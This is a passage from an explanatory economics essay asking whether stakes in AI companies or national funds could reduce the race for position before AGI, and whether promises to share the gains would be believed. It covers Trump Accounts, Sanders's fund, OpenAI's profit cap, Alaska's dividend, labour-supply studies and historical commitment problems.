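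People who sold their shares would also be selling their insurance against losing their jobs to AGI. Suppose a share will be worth $100,000 if AGI arrives and $1,000 if it doesn't. If investors think the chance of AGI is one in ten, they might pay about $10,900 for it. That is a fair price, and someone with rent to pay would be sensible to take it. But if AGI then arrives, the seller has lost both their job and the $100,000 that was supposed to replace their income.

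### Locks, vesting and shares that nobody can sell

A lock lets people own an asset but stops them from selling it before a certain date. It would have stopped the quick sales in Russia, but it also makes the asset useless in an emergency. If an American parent loses a job to AI in 2027, the family cannot withdraw money from the child's Trump Account, even to pay the rent. The parent might borrow privately against the account on bad terms, unless the law makes such loans unenforceable, as Altman suggested for future distributions.

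The restrictions on withdrawing money from a Trump Account become weak once the child grows up. A 20-year-old who withdraws $3,000 for rent can probably treat $1,000 of it as an emergency and pay a $200 penalty on the rest, plus income tax. If the $3,000 stayed in the account until age 59½ and grew at 6% a year, it would become about $30,000 before tax and inflation. The National Women's Law Center's *530A Accounts also known as Trump Accounts FAQ* (2026) predicts that children from poorer families will be more likely to need the money at 18 and so miss the later growth. A charity worker quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Ted Cruz accuses Democrats of putting politics over children* makes the opposite complaint. She thinks the account is too hard to use for young people leaving foster care, who need money for rent and emergencies at that age. Both complaints are reasonable.

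Vesting is stricter than a lock, because people do not fully own the asset until they have waited long enough. Companies use it to keep employees from leaving. In the *Noema* plan, it would give the capital time to compound, but if the plan began in 2027, nobody could spend anything before 2047. It would also give a future government 20 years to change the terms.

Shares that their owners can't sell have a long American precedent. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by creating corporations and giving their members shares, with a 20-year ban on selling. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban kept outsiders from getting the land by buying shares from people who needed cash. But members also can't sell their shares to pay for surgery, and no outside bidder can take over a badly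 run corporation and replace its managers. Children born after 1971 got no shares automatically, so the corporations have had to decide whether to issue new ones or let the young wait to inherit. A national scheme could avoid this by giving each newborn a share and cancelling it at death.

A government could also unlock accounts for people who lose their jobs. In 2020 Australia let people hurt by the pandemic withdraw up to A$20,000 from their superannuation, and more than three million of them took out over A$35 billion. The withdrawals helped people when they needed money, but left some with almost nothing for retirement. If AI put millions out of work at once, they might all sell their shares at the same time and push the price down, though the price might not fall if AI companies were making enormous profits.

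The best compromise may be to lock the capital and pay out an income from it. The holder of a $10,000 account might get $400 a year from dividends and small sales of shares, but could never sell the rest. This would remove most of the resale problem and give the holder a little money straight away. But the account would then differ little from a common fund, and its main advantage over one would be the holder's legal title.

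### The whole market or AI companies alone

As with a national fund, AI shares are good insurance only if AI companies keep the profits, and an individual may have nothing else to fall back on. Suppose someone has $10,000 either in AI companies alone or in an index in which AI companies make up 30%. The returns below are invented to show how the two could differ:

| | AI companies' shares | Other shares | AI-only account | Index account |
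|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes the job and AI companies keep the profits | 4 times | 1.5 times | $40,000 | $22,500 |
| AI takes the job but competition passes the gains to the companies that use AI | 0.8 times | 2 times | $8,000 | $16,400 |
| AI disappoints and the job survives | 0.4 times | No change | $4,000 | $8,200 |

The AI-only account pays far more in the first case. But someone buying insurance should care most about the worst case in which they lose their income, and in that case the index pays twice as much. The index would still miss gains that went to foreign firms or landowners, unless it also held world shares and some property. One SpaceX share would be very poor insurance, because SpaceX could fail while AI succeeded.

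Indexes also exclude companies that have not gone public. At the start of 2026 an index fund held neither SpaceX nor Anthropic, so its owners gained from Anthropic's rise before its listing only through listed companies that had invested in it. Cannon's technology index would have missed that rise too. A levy that private companies paid in shares would capture such gains, which is the best argument for adding some AI shares to an index.

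### What a 25-year-old could count on

Consider an American who is 25 at the end of 2026 and expects AGI in 2031. If each plan began in 2027 on the terms its backers describe, this is what it would offer:

| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | What a 25-year-old could spend by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | Law | Nothing, because they are too old |
| Trump Accounts for under-40s | Announced, apparently with no bill yet | Unknown |
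| Innovation Accounts | Opinion article | Any gains, perhaps every two years |
| American Equity Fund | Essay from 2021 | Yearly payments of cash and shares |
| *Noema* plan | Idea in a magazine | Nothing before 2047 |
| California's order | Reviews by state agencies | Nothing |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Promise on X | Nothing, because only children qualify |

The plans that would pay out in time are the furthest from becoming law. A baby born in 2026 is better off, because it has a legal title to capital that a future Congress would find awkward to take away, but it cannot use the money before 2044. For now, the 25-year-old's most dependable way to own capital before AGI is to save part of a salary and buy an index fund, so anyone who takes the forecast seriously will want a bigger salary.

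## Are the proposed stakes large enough to change what people do?

A 25-year-old working long hours to build savings might work less if one of these plans became law and paid enough. At today's share prices, even the largest plan would pay each American less in a year than a typical full-time worker earns in a week.

### What each stake is worth per person

The table divides each stake equally among about 343 million Americans, except for the SpaceX share, which only children would get. It assumes a yearly payment of 5% of the stake's value, the rate in Sanders's bill. That rate is generous, since Norway tries not to exceed 3%, which would make every payment 40% smaller. The last column compares the payment with median full-time pay in the United States, about $63,000 a year.

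| Stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5% | Rise in value needed to pay $63,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SpaceX share per child | One share at $137.92 | $138 | $7 | 9,100 times |
| 5% of OpenAI | 5% × $1.25 trillion = $62.5 billion | $182 | $9 | 6,900 times |
| Anthropic's fund | 850 million shares × $122.18 = $104 billion | $303 | $15 | 4,200 times |
| 5% of six leading developers | 5% × $15.52 trillion = $776 billion | $2,260 | $113 | 560 times |
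| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion, as his office claims | $20,400 | $1,020 | 62 times |

At median pay, a worker earns $9 in about 18 minutes and $113 in less than four hours. Leaving out children would raise each payment by about a quarter. If children are included, a family of four would get four payments, but under Sanders's plan these would still total only about $4,000.

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is less certain than some of the other values because the company has no market price. The figure comes from Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. According to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), the company had wanted at least $1.4 trillion in September and was still looking for investors at the lower figure on 1 December. Older estimates of the 5% gift are too low. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving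 US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put it at $42.6 billion, or $124 a person, using the March valuation.

The six developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. ПРАЙМ's *Nvidia опустилась на третье место в списке крупнейших компаний мира* (2026) gives late-November values of $3.64 trillion for Microsoft, $3.61 trillion for Nvidia and $3.34 trillion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Jagran Josh's *Top 10 Biggest Companies in the World by Market Cap (December 2026)* (2026) gives Meta's value in rupees, equivalent to roughly $1.6 trillion.

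Anthropic's share price moves so fast that any figure for its fund soon goes out of date. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December. In those eight days, an equal share of the fund would have risen from $183 to $303. The higher price is about 2% below the apparent threshold at which the board could give the fund more shares, which would raise the yearly payment from $15 to about $22.

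Published valuations of the whole company also differ, depending on whether they include shares that employees have a right to but do not yet own. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives $1.5 trillion with those shares and $1.1 trillion without them, both at the offer price. The table avoids this problem by using the number of shares the fund received.

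Sanders's $7 trillion is harder to check, because his levy would take half of a company's AI business but none of its other businesses. Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would be worth about $3.5 trillion, or $10,100 a person, and would pay each person $506 a year. To reach $7 trillion, the fund would need half of about $7 trillion more in AI business. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are together worth about $11 trillion, but that includes Windows, web advertising and Amazon's warehouses. Sanders's estimate is possible, but it seems to include a lot of ordinary business as AI.

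Musk's gift has grown since October. Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that SpaceX will create a new share for every active Trump Account and that Musk will match it with one of his own. The two shares are worth $276. Musk has also promised another share every year but hasn't explained how this would work. A newborn who received one a year for 18 years would have shares worth about $2,500 at today's price. Under temporary Treasury rules, families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the account's childhood period ends if that comes sooner. The $7 a year in the table is therefore only for comparing the gift with the other plans.

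The sums would be even smaller for people outside the United States. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calculates that $1 trillion divided among everyone on Earth would be almost $122 each. Anthropic's fund would come to about $13 per person and pay each person 63 cents a year.

A fund could help each recipient much more if it paid fewer people. If Anthropic limited its payments to people who had lost their work to AI, the fund could pay median wages to about 82,000 of them at 5% a year. Those payments would transform their lives, but nobody deciding today whether to join the race for position could know that they would receive one.

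### How far AI companies would have to rise

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that dividends from 5% of one industry will not replace wages on a large scale. That is clearly right at today's prices, but people who expect AGI soon do not expect those prices to last. A stake that pays $113 now might pay far more in the future they are worried about.

For Sanders's fund to pay everyone $63,000 a year, the companies would have to become 62 times as valuable. Together they would then be worth about $870 trillion, more than seven times what the world produced in 2025. If their value grew by 10% a year, this would take about 43 years, and longer after inflation. If it doubled every year, it would take six years. At that rate, the 5% stake in six companies would take a little over nine years to pay the same amount, and the stake in OpenAI alone would take nearly 13.

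Laine thinks the economy might eventually double every few months. At that speed, even the small stakes would pay a good income within a few years if the fund kept its percentage of each company. So someone who believes the most extreme forecasts has less reason to dismiss a 5% stake than someone who expects AI to be just very profitable. But other people's shares would grow just as fast, so there would still be a reward for getting ahead. An employee with $1 million in the same companies would have $62 million by the time Sanders's fund could replace a wage.

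The dangerous period may come before any of this growth. If someone loses their job to AI in 2029 and the shares have only tripled, the 5% stake in six companies would pay them about $340 a year.

In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke argue that both Altman's plan and Sanders's are too small. They imagine the government selling a tenth of the shares from Altman's plan each year while the rest gain 10% a year. This would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. Each American would get roughly $260 in the first year and $600 in the tenth. The payments would then stop, just when AGI might have made the money necessary.

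Hill and Menke would rather have the Treasury borrow $200 billion a month for ten years and buy index funds. They expect the $24 trillion invested to grow to $45 trillion. After repaying the loans, the government would have about $21 trillion, or $61,000 a person, which could pay each person around $3,100 a year at 5%. However, they seem to subtract only the $24 trillion borrowed, not the interest on it. At 4.5% a year, the interest would come to about $6 trillion and cut the payment to roughly $2,200. If shares returned no more than the government paid to borrow, nothing would be left to pay out. The plan would also pay nothing for its first ten years.

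### What people do with unearned money

Sanders's $1,020 is close to the dividend Alaska already pays. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether that dividend had made people work less. Nearly every Alaskan received it, so they compared Alaska after the dividend began in 1982 with a mix of other states, weighted to resemble Alaska in the years before.

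The yearly dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu think some people wanted to work less, but that Alaskans spent much of the money locally, which created jobs for others.

A much larger payment had a modest effect. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Altman helped to fund, chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. They were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas and Illinois, and had low incomes, so for many households the larger payment was a big addition. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Compared with the $50 group, people who got $1,000:

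- were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force
- worked about 1.3 hours less a week
- earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments

They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were also about 10% more likely to be looking for a job and could be more selective, but they did not end up in better jobs.

The OpenResearch payments were nearly 12 times as large as Sanders's dividend. If people responded in proportion, the dividend would reduce the working week by about seven minutes.

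Lotteries give evidence on bigger sums. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) matched a large sample of Swedish lottery players to tax records. Because winners may differ from people who never play, they compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Annual earnings fell by about $1.10 for every $100 won. The drop began soon after the win and lasted for years.

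Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) found a response about twice as large in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*. They used American tax records to compare people who had just won the lottery with people who would win a few years later. Each extra $100 won reduced a household's earnings by about $2.30 a year. Higher-income households cut back more than poorer ones, which is mildly encouraging if the aim is to get well-paid engineers to slow down.

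If people treated their part of a national fund like a lottery prize, these results would give a rough idea of its effect:

| Wealth per person | Fall in yearly earnings, Swedish estimate | Fall in yearly earnings, American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $2,260 (5% of six developers) | $25 | $52 |
| $20,400 (Sanders's fund) | $224 | $469 |
| $1 million | $11,000 | $23,000 |

On these estimates, people would work one or two hours less a year with the 5% stake, and about one or two days less with Sanders's fund. If the estimates hold for sums as large as the million dollars in the last row, a typical worker who suddenly received that much would go on earning most of their old salary, so people evidently work for reasons besides need or think they need a great deal.

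### Quitting the chase, or paying for a bigger gamble

Fewer hours in an ordinary job do not always mean that someone has stopped competing. They might be spending the time on a start-up.

In the early 2000s, a French reform led more people to start businesses by making failure less painful. Unemployed people had generally lost their benefits if they started a business. The reform let them keep part of the benefits while the business was young, and return to full benefits if it failed. In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) found that the number of new firms then rose by roughly a quarter. The new firms started out smaller but survived about as often as earlier ones.

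The OpenResearch trial gave a weaker result. People who received $1,000 a month became more interested in starting a business, and by the third year Black participants and women were more likely to say they had started one or helped to start one. But the group as a whole showed no clear increase. A payment that people know will end in three years may not be a good basis for starting a company that takes five years to make a profit.

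A windfall leads only some people to take more risk with investments. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2021) again used the Swedish lotteries. Among people who had owned no shares, winning $150,000 raised the chance of owning some by 12 percentage points, but most still stayed out of the stock market. Among people who already owned shares, winning had no clear effect on whether they still owned any.

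The same money can reduce the race for position or add to it, depending on what a person couldn't afford to do before. It could allow one person to leave an AI laboratory and another to start an AI company.

The proposed dividends are mostly too small to change what people do. A would-be founder who needs $30,000 to live for a year would have to collect Sanders's payment for nearly 30 years to cover it. If the founder could sell the $20,400 stake that generates the payment, the money would cover about eight months. A plan that gives people shares they can sell is therefore more likely to fund new risky ventures than one that only pays out the income from those shares in small yearly amounts.

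These studies also count every new business the same way. Someone who founds an AI company before it is "too late" may be trying to secure a permanent place above everyone else, but that is hardly the aim of someone who opens a hair salon because they can finally afford to.

### What the studies leave out

In all of these studies, people could assume that next year would be much like this one. None of the studies changed anyone's belief about whether standings were about to become permanent.

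That belief could make people respond much less to the same payment. A 30-year-old lottery winner who works less this year can make up the lost income at 40, but someone who expects wages to disappear in 2031 can't, so each hour of work before then is worth more to them. If they want $1 million in savings by that date, a $20,400 stake gives them 2% of it, and they still need about $980,000 more in under five years.

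But the prospect of AGI could also make people respond more to a guaranteed income. Ordinary workers already have some protection because they can usually find another job. If people think AGI will take that protection away, a guaranteed income would replace something they expect to lose, and might calm them more than winning the lottery calms a Swedish worker today.

Lottery winners also move ahead of their neighbours, whereas an equal payment to everyone leaves the order unchanged. If winners relax partly because they have risen, the lottery studies overstate the effect of a universal payment. Alaska's dividend goes to everyone, but it has never replaced the wages of a whole population. And most of the OpenResearch participants were not people choosing between jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

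One recent experiment comes closer, because it varied when people were told AI would arrive. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed about 2,400 American adults. Some read that AI would transform work by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group read no forecast. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a basic income. This suggests that a short article cannot easily create the urgency people describe in San Francisco. Menon and Zhang offered nobody money and did not study how hard people worked, so their experiment does not show what people who feel that urgency would do if they had a stake. No published experiment seems to have varied both the deadline and the share.

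### A study that would test the claim

Researchers could start with a laboratory experiment in which people work in groups of ten and are paid for a dull task over many rounds, with a bonus for ranking high. In half the groups, the rankings would freeze after a round that nobody knew in advance, and the frozen rankings would determine all later bonuses. In the other half, people could keep moving up or down until the end. Within each half, some groups would share none of the bonus money equally, some would share 5% of it, and some would share 50%.

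The claim predicts that sharing reduces effort more when people think their last chance is coming. A drop in effort alone would not be enough to support this, because sharing might make people work less in any contest. Suppose that sharing half the money reduced the average number of tasks from 60 to 45 when the rankings froze, and from 40 to 35 when they did not. Sharing would have removed 15 tasks in the first case and 5 in the second, and the extra reduction of 10 would support the claim. If the two reductions were equal, sharing would still reduce effort, but no more before a deadline than at other times. If people worked harder with sharing, the guaranteed share would have encouraged them to gamble.

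Some extra groups should get a fixed payment from outside while the bonuses stay the same. That would show whether people relax because they can no longer end up with nothing, or because there is less to win.

A laboratory game cannot recreate the fear of losing a career, so the next step would be a trial with engineers, graduate students and people applying to AI companies. Half would read real forecasts that put AGI a few years away, and half would read real forecasts that put it decades away, so nobody would be deceived. Half of each group would also get $5,000 of AI companies' shares in an account they could not touch until 2032. The shares would be worth $310,000 if they rose 62-fold, so they could be a large stake at a modest cost for people who believed the shorter forecasts. For the next two years, the researchers would record participants' working hours, savings, job applications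 and new companies instead of relying on their stated plans.

The trial would need about 12,500 people, or 3,100 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a stake effect that is one hour a week larger in the short-forecast group than in the other, where the effect is a reduction in weekly hours. This assumes that weekly hours typically vary by about 10 from person to person. The shares alone would cost about $31 million. A trial with 3,000 people, like OpenResearch's, could reliably detect only a difference of about two hours or more.

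Another group could get a written promise of the same shares in 2032, with nothing in an account until then. If the promise had less effect than the shares, the difference would show how much people discounted it because they did not expect to be paid.

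## Why would anyone believe that the gains will be shared?

People compete for position before AGI because of what they expect to happen after it. A government can promise everyone a share in 2032, but a graduate choosing today between an AI laboratory and a teaching job has to guess whether the government of 2032 will pay. If the graduate doubts it, even a generous promise won't change the choice much.

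People have good reason to doubt a promise to share the gains. A government that wants them to stop racing needs them to believe the promise now, but the payment is due only after AGI has arrived. By then the race is over and paying people can no longer persuade them to slow down, so whoever holds power might prefer to keep the money. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise becomes a credible commitment only if breaking it later would be impossible or would harm whoever broke it.

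### What a doubtful promise is worth

Suppose someone will have $10,000 if they lose the scramble, and the government promises them another $50,000, which they think it will pay with probability p. On average they can expect p × $50,000 from the promise, but people who fear poverty value a gamble at less than its average. One way to measure how much the promise reassures them is to find the smaller, guaranteed sum they would like just as much.

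For someone moderately afraid of poverty, each doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their well-being, as in the earlier examples with logarithmic utility. The equivalent sum is then

60,000^p × 10,000^(1 − p) − 10,000

For someone very afraid of poverty, each doubling might add only half as much well-being as the doubling before it. The equivalent sum is then

1 ÷ (p / 60,000 + (1 − p) / 10,000) − 10,000

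| Belief that the government will pay $50,000 | Worth to someone who cares only about the average | Worth to someone moderately afraid of poverty | Worth to someone very afraid of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $45,000 | $40,200 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $14,500 | $7,100 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $900 |

Going from 90% belief to certainty is worth $20,000 to the very frightened person, nearly three times as much as going from no belief to 50%. This person would rather have $10,000 today than an even chance of $50,000 after AGI. So a government that people don't fully trust may calm them more with a small payment now than with a large one later.

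Doubt that the gains will be shared can also be self-fulfilling. People who don't expect a share compete harder for position, and the winners end up with more money to spend on lobbying against sharing.

### Why elites gave poor people the vote

European elites faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. They gave poor men the vote even though poor voters would want to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites feared revolution and could make no other promise that people would believe.

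In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps after a slump or a lost war. In a dangerous year the elite can tax themselves and hand out money, but the poor know the elite can stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote lets them set the taxes themselves, so the payments continue in quiet years.

Suppose the elite can pay each poor person £10 in a year, and people value next year's money at 95% of this year's. If the elite pay only in dangerous years, and each future year has a probability q of being dangerous, a promise made in a dangerous year is worth

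10 + (0.95 × q × 10) / 0.05 = 10 + 190q

With the vote, the poor receive £10 every year, which is worth £200. If danger comes one year in ten, the elite's promise is worth £29. If a revolution would be worth £100 to each poor person, the vote will stop one but the promise won't.

In this model, a stronger workers' movement makes the vote less necessary. If four years in five are dangerous, the elite's promise is worth £162, and people have good reason to accept it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while its old elite kept real power.

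Their historical evidence comes mostly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, and Germany and Sweden became full democracies amid the unrest of 1918 and 1919. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of the increase.

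Fear fits the timing of the reforms well, though four countries can't settle the matter and other explanations are possible. Enlightenment ideals had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden acted on them, so they explain the timing less well. The Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform added most of the voters in towns, where they were weak, and lost the next election, which makes it less likely that politicians were looking for grateful new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values explain votes for women better than fear does. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) later revised their paper, but the sum above assumes only that elites pay when they are frightened.

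Most people in rich countries today can vote for sharing, unlike the workers of 1831. But *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy has had ambiguous effects on inequality after taxes. The 2000 model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away, on the grounds that excluding people would have serious drawbacks, which surely included the trouble that excluded people could cause.

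### Kings who could not borrow

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest, refused to repay the loan and demanded that his creditors renew it. His son Charles I later cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use such loans to explain why a ruler with too much power can find it hard to make promises that people believe.

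Rulers can earn trust by keeping their word for years, or they can accept rules that stop them from breaking it. North and Weingast think a good reputation is rarely enough. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little what lenders will think in ten years. Kings also robbed their creditors when they found new ones. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to lend on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars.

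After the revolution of 1688, English kings needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying interest. Lenders evidently believed the government's promises to pay. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate on government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

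The arrangement lasted because both sides wanted to keep it. The king needed money for a war with France, and Parliament, which represented the wealthy, could provide it. Parliament had also just removed a king, so its threats were believable. After AGI, people with neither capital nor useful labour would have nothing comparable to offer, like Edward's old creditors once the Italians arrived. That is a reason to give citizens capital and legal powers while the state still needs their work.

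### What would replace the strike

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that in an unlikely worst case, where machines do the work and the fighting, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income and may try to undo reforms such as public education. He also points out that governments would lose income tax just as more people needed help, and would have to bargain with the AI companies for revenue. Even a government that wanted to keep its promise to citizens might be unable to afford it.

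Trammell and Ho make a similar case against relying on a basic income. Like Laine, they start from workers losing the power to strike. They add that industry encouraged schooling and city life, which made it easier for workers to organise.

But Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little economic value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Each rich person keeps paying tax partly because the others fund a legal system that punishes anyone who evades it. Such an arrangement could continue even after labour loses its value.

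Public support for the elderly is weaker evidence than it seems that the gains will be shared. The elderly vote in large numbers, and nearly every taxpayer expects to be old one day, but someone who owns a thousand robots in 2040 will not expect to end up jobless and dependent on others. Disabled people who have never been able to work are a closer comparison. Rich countries do support them, though often with very little money.

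Trammell and Ho's kill switch is a thought experiment about giving citizens a new kind of strike. Suppose that a million people each own one machine and can turn it off. One person who did so would lose their own income and nobody else would notice. If 100,000 did it together, a tenth of the machines would stop, and the government would have to negotiate. The threat would still work if the courts had stopped protecting citizens, because no court would have to enforce it. But the owners would have to organise, and a hacker or an extremist could use the same switches. Whoever controlled the other machines might also build replacements. Switches that destroyed the machines would be worse, because the owners could not turn the machines back on to end the strike.

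Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* is more hopeful about ordinary politics. He thinks voters tolerate great fortunes partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and might tax those fortunes heavily once growth no longer depends on it. He thinks this is quite likely, provided no company can overthrow the government. He suggests finding out whether AI companies instruct their systems to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. That instruction could matter more than any promise about dividends, because a government that has lost control of the AI systems can't tax their owners.

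### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI promised to share the gains from AGI long before there were any. When it created a profit-making arm in March 2019, it capped what investors and employees could receive (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The company said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", but also that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

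Later investors had lower profit caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that OpenAI negotiated a cap with each of them, and that Altman apparently described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". A company can return eight times its investors' money without building AGI, so these caps could start to cost investors money much sooner than the original ones.

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would drop its profit caps. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman thought better access to capital would make it easier for the company to buy other firms. In a letter OpenAI published, he wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

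The change took effect that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and everyone now holds ordinary shares with no limit on their value. So the nonprofit gave up a claim on everything above the caps and got a fixed percentage instead. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how rich the company becomes. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the caps together limited investors and employees to $1 trillion:

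| Total returns over the company's life | The nonprofit's part under the caps | The nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The shares are better if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but the caps would have been far better if it came to dominate the economy, which is the outcome people racing for position fear. The table leaves out any later dilution of the Foundation's stake. It also leaves out a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant".

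OpenAI did all this lawfully. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and made several changes as a result, so officials who oversee charities had some influence. But the original promise was to benefit all of humanity, and the beneficiaries had no contract or vote, whereas the investors had money and a reason to want the caps removed.

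Neither arrangement promised anyone a payment. Alexander guesses that the original plan was to pay out the excess as a basic income. Taylor says the Foundation's first $25 billion will go to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. Both may be excellent causes, but funding them doesn't provide an income to a person deciding whether to leave the race.

### A cheque in Alaska and a rule in Norway

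Alaska had paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982, and a state law set the amount by a formula based on the Permanent Fund's earnings. In 2016, after falling oil prices had left the state with a huge budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court sided with the governor. The constitution forbids the state to reserve most revenue permanently for a particular purpose, and the court held that the amendment creating the fund did not exempt the dividend. Legislators therefore had to approve the money each year, and the governor could veto it, regardless of the formula.

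Voters minded, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after campaigning for a full dividend, but legislators went on setting smaller ones. Alaska has no state income tax, and many politicians preferred to shrink the dividend rather than introduce one. Alaskans have therefore been able to count on a payment every autumn, but not on its size. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and legislators have left the principal alone.

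Norway's spending rule has less legal force than Alaska's formula, but governments have mostly followed it. Parliament endorsed the rule in 2001 as a guideline that let governments spend about 4% of the fund a year over time. The government lowered the figure to 3% in 2017. Spending exceeded the guideline in the early 2000s and during the pandemic in 2020, which the rule allows in bad years, and then came back down. The main parties support the rule, so a government that ignored it would have to justify that to its own supporters as well as its opponents.

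The rule has also been fairly easy to keep, because the fund has grown so much that governments could obey it and still spend more in most years. The rule also solves a different problem, since it stops today's voters from spending money that belongs to later ones. Norway has never had to show that it would keep supporting people whose work had no market value.

### Promises that are harder to break

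A government can break a promise of future payments by doing nothing, but if citizens receive shares now, somebody has to take them away. OpenAI's Foundation holds shares that it would have to agree to give up. Anthropic's fund also owns its first 5%, but the board can refuse every later increase.

An irrevocable trust goes further, because the donor cannot take the assets back. Trustees hold them and have a legal duty to use them as the trust's terms require. If the terms give every adult citizen a right to payment as a beneficiary, anyone who isn't paid can sue. If the trust exists for a broad charitable purpose, the public usually has to rely on an attorney general to act. A trust also works only if the donor can't replace the trustees and the government obeys judges.

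A constitution can protect a fund from an ordinary majority, but only the parts that it mentions. To protect people's incomes, it would have to set how much the fund pays out, or at least require the fund to pay out a minimum share of its value. That would leave less money for emergencies. Such an amendment would also be very hard to pass in the United States, where three quarters of the states must approve it.

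When Britain closed the Child Trust Fund scheme, children kept their existing accounts because they legally owned them. But a future government could still tax the income from such accounts at 90%, which would make them nearly worthless. Ownership protects people best when powerful people own the same kind of asset, because a tax on everybody's index funds would also hit the rich.

Large numbers of voters can protect a payment that isn't legally guaranteed. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers do not have a property right to future Social Security pensions. Congress has since raised the retirement age and taxed some of the benefits, but it has never stopped paying the pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them. Voters have probably defended pensions more strongly than Alaska's dividend because pensioners live on the money, while most Alaskans treat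 the dividend as a bonus. If so, a stake of $100 a year would be too small for people to fight over, as well as too small to change what they do.

Requiring several independent bodies to agree before payments can end can make the payments much more likely to last. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the legislature wants to end them. If it can act alone, the payments have an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If a court must also agree, and is just as likely to want to end them but decides independently, the chance of losing them falls to 4% a year and the chance that they last ten years rises to 66%. Also requiring the agreement of an independent board of trustees, with the same 20% chance of wanting to end them, raises that to 92%.

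AGI could make those figures far too optimistic, because the three might not stay independent. A company or president controlling the most powerful AI could pressure legislators, judges and trustees at the same time. If all three always gave way together, three guards would be no better than one. Keeping some of the assets abroad, as Norway does, would help against a hostile government at home, unless the foreign companies or governments gave way too.

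### Wanting a share and expecting one

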